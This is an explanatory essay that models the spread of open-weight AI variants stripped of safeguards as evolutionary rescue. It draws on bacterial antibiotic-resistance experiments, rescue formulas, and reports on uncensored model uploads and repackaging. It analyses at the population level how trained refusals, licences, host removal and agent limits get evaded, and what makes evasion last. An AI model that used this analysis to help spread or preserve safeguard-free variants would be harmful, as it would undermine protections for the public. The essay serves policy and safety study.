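# How populations of open AI models adapt around safety restrictions

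## What does it mean for a population of AI models to evade a restriction?

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find good values for these numbers through a long and expensive training process. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published this file, so anyone can copy it, alter it and run it on their own machines. With a closed model, the company keeps the file private, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

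Open-weight is a weaker term than open source. Many "open" releases leave out the training data or part of the code, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild these models from scratch, but they can still modify them. The most advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Once people have copies of a model, the developer cannot recall them or force a correction onto them.

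Fine-tuning means training a finished model on more data, such as medical notes or text in a minority language, so that it does a particular job better. It starts from the published parameters and takes only a small fraction of the effort of training the original. People also merge models, combining the parameters of two or more into one. A model altered in either way is called a variant. Many other uploads are compressed copies, whose makers store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Compression also changes the parameters, but its purpose is to make the model easier to run, so it makes more sense to treat a compressed file as another copy of the model it came from.

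*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning as a tree of models, with links from each parent to its children. The root is a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned. Every other model has one parent and starts from that parent's parameters. A merged model has several parents, so it does not fit the tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen compressed. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, yet the family had reached 147 models and five generations by the time of the researchers' snapshot.

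### One broken safeguard, or many copies of it

A restriction is any measure meant to stop a harmful use of a model. One familiar example is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which a single person can defeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes removing such safeguards from open-weight models as quick and cheap. If that person keeps the modified model on a laptop, one safeguard has failed and nothing else has changed.

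*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and re-release it, so that ordinary users who could never have done the work can download the result. Redistributors are accounts that repackage other people's variants to make them easier to run. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each model whose maker had deliberately removed its safeguards, and only 24% of those makers did any repackaging themselves.

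A population of AI models evades a restriction when it contains many variants, the restriction fails to stop some of them (the evading variants), and people copy and use those more than the others. Whether this happens depends only partly on how hard a single safeguard is to break. A safeguard that takes an expert a month to remove may still fail across the population if the expert publishes the result and many people adopt it.

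### What selection needs

This is natural selection in outline. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes its core requirement as a combination of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. That requirement isn't specific to genes, or even to living things, so it makes sense to look for the same ingredients among AI models.

Variation is easy to establish because variants of the same model can differ in whether they refuse a given request, as well as in size, language or licence.

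A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's parameters, so the child of an evading variant should normally evade too, unless its maker trains the refusals back in. This is an inference from how fine-tuning works, and the relevant measurements are indirect. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels attached to models, such as licence, language and task, and found that members of a family resemble one another more than random pairs do. They also found that two children of the same parent tend to be more alike than parent and child, which is unusual for asexual reproduction. They attribute this to rapid changes in a common direction. However, the labels do not record how a model responds to harmful requests.

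The 10a Labs data show that some evading variants spread much faster than others. One producer's 192 models led to roughly 1,800 repackaged copies, more than nine per model, compared with the average of 2.4. But the data don't show whether evading variants as a group spread faster than ordinary ones, because 10a Labs collected only models without their original safeguards.

A model variant's fitness is the rate at which it is copied or gains use in a given environment. A variant that does well on a site with no bans may do badly on one that enforces a ban. Fitness also differs from quality, because a mediocre variant that installs in one step may spread faster than a better one that takes several. Selection is the change in the population's make-up that results when variants differ in fitness and pass on the traits responsible.

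*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the correspondence with biological evolution. A trained model corresponds to an organism, its training run corresponds to the organism's development, and selection acts only between models. The paper proves that model lineages meet the Darwinian conditions if they inherit from their parents, vary, and are reused more often the better they perform in deployment. This result is conditional, and the paper offers it as a framework for hypotheses and experiments. It describes its full population model as more plausible for small controlled populations than for commercial markets.

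### Evolutionary rescue

Selection can change a population without affecting whether it survives, but in evolutionary rescue, survival depends on it. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) defines evolutionary rescue as a population adapting quickly enough to survive an environmental change that threatens it with extinction. After the change, the average individual no longer replaces itself, so the population shrinks. If a rare type can still more than replace itself, it becomes more numerous while the others decline. Orr and Unckless, following the biologist John Maynard Smith, call this "a race against extinction".

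Antibiotic resistance is a clear example of a population evading a restriction. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) grew cultures of a common bacterium, added doses of streptomycin that kill nearly all its cells, and counted the survivors over 53 hours. Every treated culture shrank at first. Some kept shrinking until, between hours 30 and 53, the researchers could find no living cells. Others shrank for 20 to 30 hours and then grew again with the drug still present. Of the cultures that recovered, 96.8% had become resistant, while 96.4% of those that died out were still sensitive at the last count before extinction.

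Plotted over time, the numbers in a rescued population make a U. Orr and Unckless explain the shape as two curves added together, one for the original type in decline and one for the rare type in growth. Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose 10,000 sensitive cells shrink by 10% each generation, while 10 resistant cells grow by 10% and escape early loss by bad luck. The total after t generations is

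10,000 × 0.9^t + 10 × 1.1^t.

By generation 20 the total has fallen to about 1,280 cells, only 67 of them resistant. It reaches its lowest point, near 530, in generation 35, when the two types are about equally common. By generation 60 it is back above 3,000, and nearly all the cells are resistant.

The left side of the U can mislead anyone judging a restriction. At generation 20 the treatment seems to have worked because total numbers are down by 87%, but the resistant type, which will later reverse the decline, has grown almost sevenfold. Counting the resistant type separately gives earlier warning than counting the total. Ramsayer and colleagues found something similar in their more diverse cultures. During the first 22 hours, when every culture was still shrinking, those that would later recover were already declining less steeply.

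All of this is established biology. No published study appears to have fitted a rescue model to data on AI models, so applying the idea to them is an inference. It also requires specifying which population is supposed to shrink.

### Four kinds of restriction

Refusals trained into a model are stored in its parameters, so every copy has them, and descendants inherit them until someone's changes weaken them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning. Refusals don't fit the rescue picture well, because people freely copy models that refuse, so those models are under no threat. Instead, the group of models in use that comply with a given harmful request should shrink.

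**Licence terms** are legal conditions on what users may do with a model, and they don't change the model file itself. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly put to Chinese military use even though the licence explicitly prohibited it. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drifted from restrictive towards permissive across generations of models, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms. Even when a descendant model keeps the original wording, that doesn't prove its users comply with it.

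**Removal by a host** takes a model off a platform that stores and distributes models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find copies that others have stored or rehosted. Uploading the identical file elsewhere doesn't create a new variant. Biologists would call this demographic rescue, in which arrivals from outside keep a population going without adaptation. Evolutionary rescue would require a heritable change, such as one that lets a new variant escape the host's rules or searches.

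**Limits on what an agent may do** can block certain tools, cap spending, or require a person to approve an action before it happens. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. Here the population consists of running agents and their set-ups, meaning the model, instructions and tools that an operator can duplicate. Operators copy set-ups when they keep and reuse the ones that perform best.

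| Restriction | What should shrink | What would show that the restriction lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Use of models that comply with a given harmful request | Descendants still refuse after further fine-tuning, and evading variants stay rare in use |
| Licence terms | Use of the model for prohibited purposes | Descendants carry the terms and users keep to them |
| Removal by a host | Public copies, counted across all hosts | The model does not return under other accounts, in other formats or on other hosts |
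| Limits on agents | Agents and set-ups that take the forbidden action | The action stays rare while operators go on changing and copying agents |

### Stored files, active use and harmful use

Open-weight models have no clear end point comparable to extinction in biology, because nobody can confirm that the last private copy is gone. A restriction therefore lasts only in the sense that it keeps some quantity below a stated level for a stated time. That quantity could be, for example, the number of stored files, the amount of active use or the amount of harmful use.

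In the 10a Labs data, new applications built on models without their safeguards began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before uploads of such models surged. The applications, which 10a Labs counted on the code-sharing site GitHub, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. A registry that let developers fetch a model with one command was maturing, and 10a Labs links the timing to this easier installation. The surge in uploads began in November 2025 and peaked in early 2026, at 879 to 1,077 a month, so a regulator watching only uploads would have missed the earlier change.

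Counting evading models or applications does not measure the harm they cause. 10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. That share is rough because it comes from an AI classifier without human validation, and a malicious program on GitHub may have no users at all. A capable person can also do damage with a single evading copy, which would go unnoticed in a count of files. A host that removes models might therefore cut downloads sharply without affecting the worst uses. Removal would still have some value, as the UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread even though nobody can undo its release.

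### Speed, diversity and cost

Three features of a restriction and the population under it should affect the outcome of the race. The first is the restriction's speed. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* separates gradual deterioration, such as climate change, from a single abrupt change, such as spraying a field. Restrictions on AI models also range from gradual to abrupt. A host can delete a model in an afternoon, whereas a new licence term applies only from the next release, and older copies keep their old terms. A slow restriction gives people time to store copies and make evading variants before it takes full effect.

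Diversity matters because a diverse population is more likely to contain variants that evade a restriction when it begins (existing variation), rather than depending on variants that first arise afterwards (new variation). Ramsayer and colleagues tested this difference by exposing diverse cultures and cultures grown from a single clone to an antibiotic. Between 60% and 80% of the diverse cultures recovered, against 40% of the single-clone cultures, and the diverse cultures had on average more than ten times as many resistant mutants. In pests, by contrast, resistance is usually absent before the first spraying and must arise anew. A newly released model resembles these pests in that it has no public variants yet, while an old and popular model family has accumulated variants for years before a ban reaches it.

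The remaining feature is the fitness cost, the disadvantage an evading variant has where the restriction does not apply. If removing a model's refusals also damaged its general abilities, the resulting variant would attract few users in ordinary conditions and would probably be rare when a restriction arrived. Without this disadvantage, evading variants can build up unnoticed before the restriction. The bacterial results only hint at a fitness cost. In the experiment comparing diverse and clonal cultures, the rescued cultures ended up less dense than untreated ones. Resistance could have slowed their growth, or they could merely have spent a day or more dying before they started to recover.

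## How is the chance of rescue calculated?

Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt coined the term evolutionary rescue in 1995, in *When Does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* They modelled an abrupt change in the environment. In *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, they restate the model for a trait that varies smoothly and depends on many genes, such as tolerance of heat. The new environment favours one value of the trait. The further the population's average lies from that value, the fewer surviving offspring its members leave.

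Three equations carry the population from one generation to the next:

N(t+1) = W(t) × N(t)

W(t) = W_max × exp[−d(t)² / 2V]

d(t+1) = k × d(t)

N(t) is the number of individuals in generation t, and W(t) is the average number of surviving offspring each one leaves. d(t) is the distance between the population's average trait and the favoured value. k is the fraction of that distance left after one generation, and it is smaller when offspring inherit the trait more faithfully. W_max is the value of W(t) when d(t) is zero. V is larger when the environment tolerates deviations better and when individuals differ more in the trait. exp[x] means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

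Suppose a population would grow by 20% a generation if it were well adapted, but after the change it shrinks by about 20% instead. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining distance, the decline ends after four generations, with the population at about 63% of its starting size. If each generation closes only 2%, the decline lasts 20 generations and the population falls to 14% of its starting size.

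These equations never bring a population to exactly zero, because each generation only multiplies its size by some fraction. According to Barfield and Holt's *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore chose a critical size below which they expected extinction. If the critical size is 100, the slowly adapting population stays above it when it starts with 10,000 members, since its lowest point is about 1,400. When it starts with 500, it falls to 71. The method separates safe populations from endangered ones, but it doesn't give the probability that an endangered population survives.

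### The one-gene model

*Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr and Unckless, 2008) calculates the probability of rescue directly, without using a critical size. In its model, a change in a single gene is enough to save an individual's descendants, as often happens with resistance to antibiotics and insecticides. The population therefore contains only two types. The original type shrinks by a fraction r each generation. The evading type has an advantage s over the original, so it grows by s − r. Rescue requires s to be greater than r, because otherwise the evading type also shrinks, though more slowly.

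A type that grows on average can still disappear while it is rare. For example, if an evading copy leaves 1.05 offspring on average, and the actual number varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution, the copy has a 35% chance of leaving none. Each offspring it does leave has the same chance of leaving none.

To find the chance that a copy's line of descendants survives for good, call that chance π and write g for the growth rate s − r. The line dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out. With Poisson offspring numbers this gives

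1 − π = exp[−(1 + g)π].

When g is small, the solution is close to 2g, an approximation that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. A copy that grows by 5% a generation therefore has about a 10% chance of founding a lasting line (the exact figure is 9.4%). The approximation is far off for fast-growing types. It would give a copy that leaves two offspring on average a 200% chance, when the true value is about 80%. *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) solves the exact equation for such cases.

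The last step is to count the evading copies that get a chance to survive. If the population starts with N0 individuals and a fraction p0 of them already evade, there are N0·p0 evading copies at the start.

More copies arise during the decline. Let u be the chance that an original parent's offspring is of the evading type. In the first generation the N0 originals produce N0·u new evading copies on average. A generation later only N0(1 − r) originals remain, so they produce N0·u(1 − r), and so on:

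N0·u + N0·u(1 − r) + N0·u(1 − r)² + … = N0·u/r.

The sum is finite because the decline also removes the parents that could produce new evading copies. Orr and Unckless describe this as a ceiling on the chance that new mutations save a population, and find that the ceiling is often low for reasonable parameter values.

Each copy fails with probability of about 1 − 2(s − r), and the population dies out only if every copy fails. If the copies succeed or fail independently, multiplying their chances of failure and subtracting the result from one gives, to a good approximation,

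P = 1 − exp[−2·N0·(s − r)·(p0 + u/r)].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| P | Probability of rescue | To be calculated |
| N0 | Number of individuals when the change happens | 10,000 |
| p0 | Fraction of them that already evade | 0 or 0.001 |
| u | Chance that an original's offspring is of the evading type | 0.000001 |
| r | Fraction by which the original type shrinks each generation | 0.05 |
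| s | Advantage in growth of the evading type over the original | 0.10 |

*Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, points out that the same mathematics appeared in medicine long before the term "rescue" did. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many bacterial cultures from a few cells each, spread them on dishes under a lethal stress, and counted the resistant colonies. The share of dishes with at least one colony is in effect a probability of rescue. Their equation for this share has the same form as the formula above, but assumes that every resistant cell survives. In 1966 S. Nissen-Meyer included the random loss of resistant cells in a model of antibiotic treatment, but few later researchers cited the article.

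### A worked example

The values in the table are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for AI models. If the population starts with no evading copies, the original type produces an average of only 0.2 evading copies during its whole decline. Each evading copy has about a 10% chance of lasting, so the population survives about 2% of the time. If the population starts with ten evading copies, or one in every thousand individuals, its chance of survival rises to 64%.

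In a much harsher case, the original type halves every generation (r = 0.5) while the evading type still grows by 5%. The gap between the two types, s, rises to 0.55. The original type disappears in about 14 generations rather than 180 and produces a tenth as many new evading copies. Without existing evading copies, the chance of rescue falls from 2% to 0.2%. With ten, it stays near 63%, because the harsher conditions don't affect those copies.

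Rescue is much less likely if evasion is only partial, so that the change also slows the evading type. If s stays at 0.10 and r rises to 0.09, the evading type grows by 1% a generation instead of 5%, and each copy's chance of founding a lasting line falls from about 10% to 2%. Ten existing copies then give only an 18% chance of rescue, even though the original type is declining far more slowly than in the harshest case.

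| Effect of the change | r | s − r | New copies expected | P with none at the start | P with ten at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2% | 64% |
| Much harsher, evading type unaffected | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 63% |
| Harsher, evading type slowed as well | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 18% |

If populations of AI models work the same way, which is an inference, a harsher restriction mainly guards against evading variants that nobody has made yet. It does little about those already in circulation unless it also slows their spread or reduces their number. In the moderate case, removing nine of the ten evading copies before the decline begins would cut the chance of rescue from 64% to about 11%.

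Harsher conditions can also reduce the number of variants that evade. Uecker and colleagues describe how Harmand and colleagues (2017) exposed *E. coli* to different concentrations of an antibiotic, nalidixic acid. The rate of mutation to resistance fell as the concentration rose. A mutation that protects a cell from a low dose may be useless against a high one, so u and p0 depend on the severity of the threat. The example holds both fixed when r changes, so it understates the effect a harsher treatment could have.

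According to the formula, when a population has no existing evading copies, evolution decides the outcome only in a narrow range of conditions. With s at 0.10, the chance of rescue is 16% if the original type shrinks by 1% a generation, 2% if it shrinks by 5%, and 0.2% if it shrinks by 9%. If it shrinks by 10% or more, the chance is zero because the evading type no longer grows. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, report a similarly narrow range across models of rescue by new mutations. Under milder stress the population persists without evolving, and under more severe stress it dies out even if it evolves.

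Any one of several genetic changes may be enough to save a population. Orr and Unckless let u stand for the combined rate of all such changes, provided that each works alone and gives the same advantage. If twenty changes could each save the population in the moderate case, the chance of rescue without copies already in the population would rise from 2% to 33%.

### When existing variation matters more than new variation

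In 2014, Orr and Unckless added the rule that rescue is more likely to come from evading copies that already exist than from new ones when p0 is greater than u/r. The rule comes from comparing the N0·p0 evading copies present at the start with the N0·u/r expected later. Population size cancels out, and so does the advantage s if existing and new copies share it.

In the moderate case u/r is 0.00002, or a fifth of a copy in a population of 10,000, so a single existing copy matters more than all the new ones expected during the decline. New variation becomes more important when the original type declines slowly, because it has more time to produce evading offspring. Orr and Unckless simulated populations of 10,000 that shrank by a third of one percent per generation, running 100,000 simulations for each starting condition. The formula predicts that existing and new copies matter equally when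 there are three existing copies, and the simulations agreed closely. If evading copies were at a disadvantage before the change, they would normally be rarer at the start, which would lower p0.

Although the rule compares frequencies, the chance of rescue depends on the number of copies. A frequency of one in a thousand means ten copies in a population of 10,000 but one in a population of 1,000. In the moderate case, the smaller population has about a 10% chance of rescue, compared with 64% for the larger one.

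The starting number of evading copies is often unknown, and using its average gives too high an answer. Suppose half of all populations start with 20 evading copies and half start with none. The average is ten, and the formula gives a 64% chance of rescue for ten copies. But populations with 20 copies survive 87% of the time and those with none survive 2% of the time, so the overall chance is 44%. The average misleads because the first ten copies raise the chance of survival more than the next ten do. Tanaka and Wahl avoid the error by calculating the chance of rescue for every possible starting frequency and weighting each result by how likely that frequency is.

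### The U-shaped curve

Simply adding the decline of the original type to the growth of the evading type gives the wrong U when the evading type starts from one or a few copies. Orr and Unckless derived the average size of such populations, counting only those that survive:

N(t) ≈ N0·exp[−rt] + exp[(s − r)t] / [2(s − r)].

The first term represents the declining original type, and the second represents the evading type. Without the division by 2(s − r), the second term would be the ordinary growth of one copy.

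The division accounts for the early luck of the lines that survive. In the moderate case, about 90% of single copies leave no lasting line, and those failures count as zeros in the ordinary growth curve. The surviving 10% must therefore average about ten times what the curve predicts. These copies happened to leave more offspring than expected in their first few generations, so their lines grow as if they had started with ten copies.

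Ordinary growth from one copy would put the population's low point at generation 92, with 200 individuals left. The corrected formula puts it at generation 69, with about 630 left, half of them evading. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the time of the low point as ln(2·r·N0)/s, where ln is the natural logarithm. The advantage s affects that time much more than the population size N0 or the rate of decline r, which enter only through the logarithm.

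Rescue by a new mutation takes longer, because a successful copy has to arise first. The average low point then comes at generation 76, with about 450 individuals left. Smaller populations also retain less genetic diversity, so a population saved by a new mutation may recover its numbers but end up less diverse.

Individual populations can differ widely from this average. Once the evading type has escaped early loss, the standard deviation of its numbers is about as large as their average, so a population may start growing again well before or long after generation 69. Even on the average curve, the population in the moderate case takes about 138 generations to return to its original size.

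### Testing the effect of population size

Besides comparing diverse and single-clone cultures, Ramsayer and colleagues tested the effect of N0 in a second experiment. They grew bacteria from the same mixture of five clones in wells holding either 0.2 or 1.5 millilitres. After 24 hours, the small cultures contained 0.4 to 1 billion cells and the large ones 3 to 7.5 billion. The researchers then added one of four doses of streptomycin to each culture and followed the cultures for 86 hours. Three of the 47 small cultures (6%) survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones (52%).

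The formula predicts that, all else being equal, multiplying N0 by 7.5 multiplies the expected number of successful evading copies by 7.5. Three of the 47 small cultures survived, which implies an average of 0.066 successful copies per culture. The large cultures should then have averaged about 0.5, and 39% of them should have survived. The observed rate was higher, at 52%, but a prediction based on only three survivors is unreliable. The paper also reports 29 survivors in total, one more than the sum of its two counts. If the uncounted survivor was a small culture, the prediction rises to 49%.

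The results at different doses hint that the resistant cells existed before treatment. The large cultures that died out shrank faster at higher doses, but the share of cultures that survived hardly differed between doses. The formula predicts this if the rescuing cells were already present and the doses did not slow their growth. All the rescued cultures contained cells that could grow at 200 micrograms of streptomycin per millilitre, twice the highest dose in the experiment. But the researchers didn't detect those cells before treatment, and with only 12 cultures of each size at each dose, they could have missed a moderate difference in survival.

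Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez had already tested the idea in yeast in 2009, in an experiment that Uecker and colleagues describe. They exposed yeast populations of different sizes to high concentrations of salt and recorded how their numbers fell and recovered. From the shape of the curve, they estimated how common salt-tolerant mutants had been at the start. The estimate agreed with a separate count of mutants and correctly predicted the population size below which rescue became unlikely, which was the size at which a population would contain about one mutant on average. Martin and colleagues later showed that the rescue rates in this experiment rose with population size as the formula predicts.

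Much less evidence supports the role of the evading type's growth rate. Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment testing whether a higher maximum growth rate in the new environment makes rescue more likely. The worked example's contrast between complete and partial evasion depends on a related quantity, the evading type's growth rate, so it is supported mainly by theory and simulation.

Tanaka and Wahl found an exception to the general advantage of large populations. They studied evading types that are slightly harmful before the environment changes. Selection keeps such a type rare in a large population, but the type can become common by chance in a very small one. A very small population may therefore already consist mostly of individuals that can withstand the change, so survival can be least likely at an intermediate size. Biologists don't count the survival of these very small populations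 as rescue, because a population in which the evading type is already common was never in much danger.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula applies when evading copies are rare at the start. If they are common, chance loss hardly matters and the population may not decline at all. The formula also assumes one sudden change, after which conditions stay the same. Gradual change needs different models, used mainly to find how fast conditions can worsen without outpacing the population's adaptation. Orr and Unckless also leave out migration, so every evading copy must have been in the population at the start or have arisen within it.

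The formula assumes that copies don't affect one another, but individuals usually compete for food or space. Orr and Unckless simulated populations in which crowding slowed the growth of the evading type. Rescue was less likely than the formula predicts, because most new evading copies arise early, when the population is still large and crowded. But competition can also help the evading type. As the original type dies off, it leaves more resources for the survivors, and Chevin and Bridle note that this can help a rare mutation escape early loss. Whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the chance of rescue therefore depends on how the two types compete. The assumption would also fail if copies helped one another.

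Finally, a single change must be enough to save the population. When adaptation depends on many small genetic differences, there is no single group of evading copies to count. Barfield and Holt simulated such a case with 100 starting populations that had evolved separately under the same rules, exposing each to the same sudden change 100 times. Populations survived in 44% of the runs overall, but the rate for individual starting populations ranged from 3% to 98%. The amount of genetic variation when the change came explained about half of these differences. Two populations of similar size and history could therefore have very different chances of surviving the same threat, and counting their members beforehand would not reveal the difference.

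## Which assumptions of the biological model fail for AI models?

The rescue formula assumes that evading copies arise by accident. Each offspring of the original type has the same small chance u of being an evading one, whether or not anything threatens the population. Luria and Delbrück designed their experiment to test whether bacterial mutations arise independently of the stress that later makes them useful. AI models can also lose their safeguards by accident, but people make many evading variants deliberately.

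### Variation made on purpose

If a harsher restriction makes more people try to evade it, u rises along with r. In the worked example, speeding up the decline from 5% a generation (the moderate case) to 50% cut the average number of new evading copies from 0.2 to 0.02. But if the harsher restriction also makes evading copies ten times as common among new variants, the average returns to 0.2 and the extra severity has no benefit. If it makes them a hundred times as common, the average is 2 and the chance of rescue is 18%, compared with 2% in the moderate case.

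Biologists have already made this repair, because some drugs raise the mutation rate of the cells they are meant to kill. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, modelled a treatment that begins with no resistant cells. At any moment, lasting resistant lines appear at the rate

S × μ × π,

where S is the number of sensitive cells left, μ is the mutation rate at the current dose and π is the chance that a resistant cell founds a lasting line. Adding this up over the whole treatment gives the expected number of successful mutants. A higher dose raises μ at once, when S is largest, but it also makes S fall faster. The drug's killing power levels off at high doses while the mutation rate keeps climbing, so the best dose lies somewhere in between. On a scale where killing power levelled off at about 1,000, the best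 constant dose was about 105. The maximum dose produced almost five times as many rescue mutations, although the model assumed less than a tenfold rise in the mutation rate. In 2,000 simulated treatments at each dose, cures were most common near the calculated optimum.

By analogy, making a restriction on AI models stricter could backfire if it removed few additional harmful copies but provoked many new attempts to evade it. That might happen if a host also banned harmless models that many people wanted. We would need to measure how strongly restrictions provoke evasion, and the effect could be weak.

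Licences provide better evidence that changes to AI models have a direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs and found a change in 15% of them. They could order the twenty most common licences so that 84% of the changes went the same way. If the changes were random, no order would have much more than half going the same way. But licences are only labels, and a maker can edit them without changing the model.

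### Makers who produce many variants

Bacteria also differ in how fast they mutate. Mutators are lineages with raised mutation rates, usually because their machinery for correcting copying errors is broken. Some strains of *E. coli* mutate 1,000 times as fast as typical laboratory strains. Tuffaha and Wahl (2025), in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, modelled populations of up to 10,000 cells in a worsening environment. Because most mutations are harmful, faster mutation reduced a cell's growth rate in the model, to zero at one mutation per genome per generation.

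Mutators never took over in simulations where the environment stayed constant. They sometimes took over when the environment worsened, because a mutator produced the mutation that saved the population, and its descendants inherited both that mutation and the high mutation rate. Allowing mutators to arise raised the chance of rescue by up to 40% in the cases studied. Harmful mutations limited the gain, as did the need for two rare events, the appearance of a mutator and then the rescuing mutation.

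Mutators that are already present skip the first step. If they make up a fraction α of the population and mutate F times as fast as the rest, they increase the supply of rescuing mutations by a fraction of about

(F − 1) × α,

provided that their costs are negligible. Mutators that make up 5% of the population and mutate five times as fast add 20%. If they mutate 80 times as fast, the supply grows almost fivefold. Tuffaha and Wahl link this to a laboratory study by Gifford and colleagues (2023), who added mutators of about that strength to bacterial populations and saw many rescues from antibiotics.

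A person or automated tool that produces many variants has a similar effect on the supply. One maker in the 10a Labs data had produced 192 models. The disadvantage that holds back bacterial mutators is probably smaller here, because a maker can discard failed variants without publishing them. The theory's account of how mutators spread applies less well. A mutator gene spreads because it is in the same cell as the mutation that rescues the population, whereas a maker's tools are not part of the model file. A restriction would favour prolific makers only if success brought them users, money or reputation that kept them working.

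### Stored weights do not die

*Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) lists three ingredients of a rescue model: a severe change in the environment, population size and genetic make-up that affect each other, and a risk of extinction. AI models face little or no risk of extinction, because a file on a disk doesn't age and someone can load a model years after people stopped using it.

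The closest biological equivalent is a seed bank, a reserve of dormant individuals such as seeds or spores. Schwartz, Shoemaker and colleagues (2023), in *Bacteria-phage coevolution with a seed bank*, tested one with *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that forms dormant spores when food runs out. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not attach to the spores. The researchers compared this strain with one engineered to form no spores. They moved each culture to fresh food every two days for four weeks, and each time they added spores saved from earlier cultures to the spore-forming ones.

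When the virus attacked the bacteria, their lowest density was more than 30 times as high with a seed bank as without one. The seed bank also preserved mutations in about twice as many genes. Bacteria that the virus could still infect persisted in the seed bank after they had almost vanished from the active population. But resistant bacteria took over within the first two days in both kinds of culture, so the experiment doesn't show that a seed bank makes rescue more likely.

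*Effect of the Seed Bank on Evolutionary Rescue in Small Populations* (Godineau, Theodorou and Spigler, 2024) describes the overall effect of seed banks on evolutionary rescue as uncertain, because they protect small plant populations from bad luck but also lengthen generations and can store badly adapted genes. Storing badly adapted versions should matter less for AI models, because people choose which stored file to load, while old seeds sprout whether or not they suit the new conditions.

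Storage also removes the limit on new variation, because people can make new AI variants from a single stored copy, however few people still use the model. If new evading copies kept arriving at the moderate case's initial rate of 0.01 per generation, the chance of rescue without existing variation would rise past 2%, to about 10% after 100 generations and 63% after 1,000.

The repaired biological model therefore has to count stored and active copies separately and include the rates at which people shelve AI models and bring them back. It gives the time until harmful use is likely to return above a stated level, instead of a final chance of survival. The supply of new variants would still fall eventually, as newer AI models made the old one less attractive to work on.

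Much of the work on pesticides has the same problem. Uecker and colleagues point out that many models of pesticide resistance are not strictly rescue models, because sprays miss part of a landscape and insects keep flying in, which makes eradication mostly impossible. They think the distinction makes little practical difference for many scientific questions.

### Changes that pass between families

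In the one-gene model, a useful change passes only from parent to offspring. Bacteria can also pass resistance to unrelated cells on plasmids, small rings of DNA that move from one cell to another. How much this helps depends on the plasmid. *Preceding Host History of Conjugative Resistance Plasmids* reports a laboratory comparison of six plasmids in which the density of rescued cells varied across four orders of magnitude, and one plasmid rescued none. *Beta-Lactam Sensitive Bacteria Can Acquire ESBL-Resistance via Conjugation after Long-Term Exposure* describes bacteria that gained resistance from a plasmid even after long exposure to a lethal dose of antibiotic.

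Merging can combine the parameters of separate lineages of AI models. Laufer and colleagues liken it to sexual reproduction but found it considerably rarer than other ways of making a variant. Methods and training data probably matter more, because people can reuse them on a model family that shares no parameters with the old one. A newly released model may have no variants that evade its safety restrictions, but people who want to make one can use methods and data from earlier models.

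A simple repair adds a transfer term to the growth rate of the evading type:

s − r + b × N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of originals left, and b measures how readily each evading copy leads someone to convert an original. While evading copies are rare, transfer multiplies their average number by about exp[b × N0/r] over the whole decline. If each evading copy initially leads to 0.1 conversions per generation, transfer multiplies the evading copies about sevenfold when the number of originals falls by 5% a generation, but only 1.2-fold when it falls by 50%. A fast restriction leaves little time for transfer, unless stored originals remain available for conversion.

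Gene transfer doesn't always favour resistance. *Plasmids and evolutionary rescue by drug resistance* (Tazzyman and Bonhoeffer, 2014) found that a harmless version of a plasmid can slow or stop the spread of the resistant version. AI models have no equally strong barrier, because a person can keep both a harmless variant and an evading one. In the model from *A Hamilton-Jacobi approach for the evolutionary dynamics of a model* (2025), transfer can spread unfit traits until the population dies out. That is unlikely with AI models, since a bad merge leaves its parent models intact. On balance, exchanging changes and methods between lineages should make evasion more likely.

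### Variants made in the same way

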